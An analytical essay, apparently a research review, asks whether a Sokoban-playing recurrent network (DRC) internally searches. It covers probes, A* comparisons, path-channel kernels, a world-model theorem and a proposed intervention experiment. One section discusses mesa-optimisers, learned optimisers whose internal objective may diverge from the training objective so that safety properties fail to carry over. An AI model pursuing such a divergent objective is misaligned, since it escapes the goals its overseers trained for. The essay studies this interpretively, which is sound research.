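The failure to find separate values is weak evidence that none exist, because the probe was trained to predict the critic's output. That output is a single number for the whole board, so the label was the same at all 100 squares. If the network encoded a value of 2 along one route and 5 along another, training would have pushed the probe to ignore the difference. A fairer test would label each route with the return the agent would earn by following it, which a researcher could calculate by simulating each route to the end.

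### Thinking time and A*

The second reason for doubt came from a comparison with A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of the positions it has reached and expands the one with the lowest total of moves made and estimated moves remaining. Taufeeque and colleagues estimated the remaining moves by adding up each box's distance to its nearest target, ignoring walls. They compared the number of positions A\* expanded on each level with the number of thinking steps the DRC needed to solve it.

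If the DRC ran something like A\* with the same heuristic, it should have needed more thinking steps on levels where A\* had to do more work. This correlation was weak, although levels that needed more thinking steps did tend to have longer optimal solutions.

This rules out very little, because A\* is a poor comparison for a network that works in parallel. A\* treats each arrangement of all the boxes as a separate position, so two boxes with ten possible squares each can produce 100 positions. The DRC marks both routes on one map and extends them together, in roughly the time the longer one takes. Its thinking time should therefore depend more on the length of the routes than on the number of arrangements, whether or not it is searching.

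Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search, as they define search. They accept that it might search with a different heuristic, and that their other evidence fits both search and the gradual refinement of one plan. Their level of confidence is about right, given the limits of the probe and the comparison.

### Path activations as action values

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, which shares several authors with the 2024 paper, is more favourable to the idea that the DRC searches. It lists four components of a search algorithm and looks for each in the DRC. The following table compares the DRC with two undisputed examples of search.

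| Component | A\* | MuZero | DRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Board positions | Latent states | Routes marked on the current board |
| Transition model | Rules of the game | Learned dynamics function | Extension kernels and negative signals at walls |
| What to extend next | Lowest estimated total cost | Highest score in a handwritten formula | Many routes at once, straight ahead more strongly than round corners |
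| How it chooses a plan | Length of the finished path | Averaged returns, through visit counts | Strongest activation |

The bottom-right entry is contentious. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* argues that the activations resemble action values, since each one corresponds to a square and a direction. The kernels carry signals from targets and obstacles along a route, so the activation for a box's first push depends on what lies at the far end of the route, much as in value iteration. The competition between directions also resembles choosing the action with the highest value.

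However, the activations do not behave like expected rewards, because they leave out the penalty for each step that should make a longer route less valuable. This is why the researchers could make the network prefer a planted route of 13 squares to one of 7. If this were the last box and every move pushed it, the formula above would give the short route a value of about 8.5 and the long one 6.5. A network that compared action values would have chosen the short route by a wide margin.

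The competition between directions is also biased. In a level with two equally good routes, correct action values would be equal, but the kernel that reinforces "down" is stronger than the one that reinforces "right", and this breaks the tie.

The activations might be closer to an actor's preferences than to action values. A policy also assigns a number to each action and favours the largest, but those numbers need not predict reward. Unlike preferences, action values must satisfy the Bellman equation, so checking whether the activations along a route satisfy it would be a more direct test than observing that they spread and compete.

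The revised paper examined four more DRC(3,3) networks that started from different random weights. All four had path channels and extension kernels, and in most of them the directions competed in the same way, reinforcing themselves and inhibiting one another. This makes it much less likely that the earlier analysis of the weights described an accident of training. In the original network, the pattern was in place after about 19 million steps, less than 1% of training.

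### Evaluation or repair

Bush and colleagues require a planner to evaluate its plans, and they looked for evidence of this in how the decoded routes changed. In five handcrafted levels, the network's first route could not work. In one, the route led up through a corridor, but the agent could not get underneath the box to push it. A few steps later, the network had replaced the route with a longer one that avoided the corridor.

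In five other levels, the network initially routed two boxes to the same target. In one of these, the upper-left box could reach only the leftmost target, while the lower-left box had alternatives. The network routed both boxes to the leftmost target for three ticks, then rerouted the lower-left box to a different one over the next two. Dropping one of the two routes at random would have made the level unsolvable half the time.

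Bush and colleagues also changed levels after the first step. When they added a wall across the planned route, the network found another way round in all five of their examples. From these cases, they argue that the agent applies a learned search algorithm to an implicit model of its environment.

A sceptic can explain the same corrections without assuming that the network predicts how well a plan will turn out. A push needs a free square behind the box, so a local rule could reject a route that starts from an impossible position. When two boxes are headed for the same target, the box with only one route keeps it because no alternative competes with that route, while the other box has a second route that can replace its first. On this account, the network holds one plan and repairs its faults with fixed rules.

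The responses to changed walls fit the sceptic's account quite well. The network replaced its route each time a wall blocked it, but when a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route, it switched in only three of five examples. An agent that ranked plans by predicted reward should take the shorter route, whereas a process that only repaired blocked plans would leave a working route unchanged. Bush and colleagues conjecture that the network treats some routes as complete and stops searching for alternatives. The evidence comes from ten examples in handcrafted levels, which cannot settle whether the sceptic is right.

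Taufeeque and colleagues describe another lapse. Their agent faced two equally good paths to a box, took three steps to the right, walked back and went left. The detour added 0.6 in penalties and gained nothing. After the first three steps, the path to the right was the shorter one, so an agent comparing the remaining distances would have stayed on it.

The best reply to the sceptic is that a search need not store values. Breadth-first search, a textbook method for finding shortest paths, extends every route by one square at a time and returns the first to reach the goal. It never computes how good a route is, because the shortest route gets there first. The DRC's kernels work similarly. Planting half-finished routes would mislead breadth-first search just as it misled the DRC, so that experiment shows that the network does not store route lengths, but it does not rule out search.

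"Search" seems a fair description of how the network plans a single box's route, provided the definition allows order of arrival to substitute for a value. The term is harder to defend for the whole plan, because solving a level also means deciding which box to move first and which target each box should go to, and nobody has yet shown two complete solutions competing inside the network.

### The mesa-optimiser claim

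The dispute over values bears on whether a network is an optimiser. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap is good at keeping water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching.

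Training a neural network is a form of optimisation, since it searches through possible weights. A trained network that is itself an optimiser is called a mesa-optimiser. Its objective may differ from the one used in training, in which case safety properties of the training process might not carry over to the network.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* concludes that agentic mesa-optimisers exist and that the DRC is one. It sets aside an earlier candidate, transformers that learn to fit a linear regression to examples in their input, because fitting a regression is not agentic behaviour. It also points to a harmless mismatch of the kind Hubinger and colleagues anticipated. The values in the path channels leave out the per-step penalty that is part of the training reward.

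The network at least partly meets the definition's search requirement, since it generates partial routes and rejects some of them. It meets the requirement for an explicit objective less clearly. If the objective is the strength of the path activations, the network certainly represents it, but that strength seems to measure how firmly a route has been drawn rather than what the route would achieve. If the objective is to connect boxes to targets by short routes, the network does not represent the preference for short routes as a score. According to the paper, this preference exists only in how the kernels extend routes.

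This also weakens the evidence for a mismatch. The agent usually takes the short routes that the step penalty encourages, even though its path activations do not reflect the penalty. The DRC is a convincing example of a network that has learned to plan towards an outcome. It would be a mesa-optimiser in the strict sense only if its planning process used a score to compare plans, and experiments have not yet isolated such a score.

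### World models from competence at many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at enough different goals must have learned the transition probabilities of its environment. This holds whatever the agent's architecture or training.

Their agent receives a goal along with its observations. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent counts as competent if its chance of success on every such goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

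$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof shows how to extract the estimate from the agent's choices. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.3, which an observer does not know. The observer gives the agent a goal that involves pressing the button 100 times and returning to it after each attempt. The agent must commit to one of two ways to succeed, either having the door open at most $r$ times or having it open more than $r$ times, and its choice of action reveals which one it chose.

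A perfectly competent agent bets on the more likely outcome. It bets on more than $r$ openings when $r$ is small and switches to the other bet once $r$ reaches 30. Dividing the switching point by the number of attempts gives 0.3. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition function. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which is why $\delta$ appears in the bound. With $P = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.07 for $n = 101$ and 0.007 for $n = 10{,}001$.

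Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need no such model. When the next state must satisfy the goal, an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely it is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for these goals reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability.

They tested the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from recordings of random behaviour, and longer recordings let them handle longer sequences of sub-goals. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as the theorem predicts for a competent agent.

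The result resembles value equivalence in that each extra goal narrows down the models that fit, as each extra policy or function does there. However, the result concerns the information in a policy, not how the agent computes its actions. A table listing the best action for every goal and every possible history would meet the conditions, so one could extract an accurate model from it by asking the same questions, but looking up an entry involves no prediction or search. Richens and colleagues state that they prove that a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

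The theorem does not cover the Sokoban agent either. It assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, but in Sokoban a box pushed into a corner stays there. It also assumes that the agent accepts many goals, and the DRC has only had one. The evidence that the DRC contains part of a transition model comes from its kernels.

Richens and colleagues object that using that kind of evidence to prove a world model exists risks circularity. Researchers who edit a network's representation of the world and check that its behaviour adapts implicitly assume that the agent behaves competently after the edit, and such competence already implies a world model. The objection has less force against the work on the DRC's weights, which tested what particular kernels do and in some cases predicted how the agent would fail.

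*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem beyond the fully observed environments of the original. This wider scope calls for more care with the term "world model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term remains ambiguous and that even a policy can be viewed as containing a world model. In that sense, many agents have world models, including some that never look ahead.

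### Changing a score without changing a path

A programmer can easily show that values drive MuZero's choice of plan by adding 0.5 to the value of one leaf, leaving the moves leading to it unchanged, and observing that the search favours that branch. The equivalent experiment in the DRC would change a candidate route's score but not the route itself.

Existing interventions do not quite do this. Forcing the activation at a wall to be positive changed the route itself, and removing the kernels between two directions disabled the choice. The planted routes come closest, but the researchers varied how much of each route was missing, which affects both when the route connects and how strong it is.

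The same activation marks a square as part of a route and determines how well the route competes, so these two roles are hard to separate. Combining two of these experiments could help. A researcher could take a level with two workable routes for one box, switch off the competing kernels, and let the network complete both routes. They could then multiply all the activations along the weaker route by the same factor, which keeps its squares and directions the same, and switch the kernels back on.

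Suppose the two routes have activations of 0.6 and 0.5 at the box's square. If activation works as a score and the competition is unbiased, multiplying the weaker activation by more than 1.2 should flip the choice. The kernels favour some directions, so the exact threshold would first have to be measured in unedited levels. A probe should be used to confirm that both routes are intact before the competition resumes. Edits of the same size elsewhere on the board should not affect the choice.

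A flip at the predicted point would show that the network chooses by strength of activation, but not that the strength reflects a predicted outcome. To test that, the researcher would have to edit only the far end of a route, for example by weakening the signal from its target while keeping every square marked. If the change travelled back to the box and reversed the choice, the network would be evaluating a first push by where the route leads. If the route disappeared starting from that end, or the choice depended only on the activations next to the box, the sceptic's account of local repair would become more plausible.
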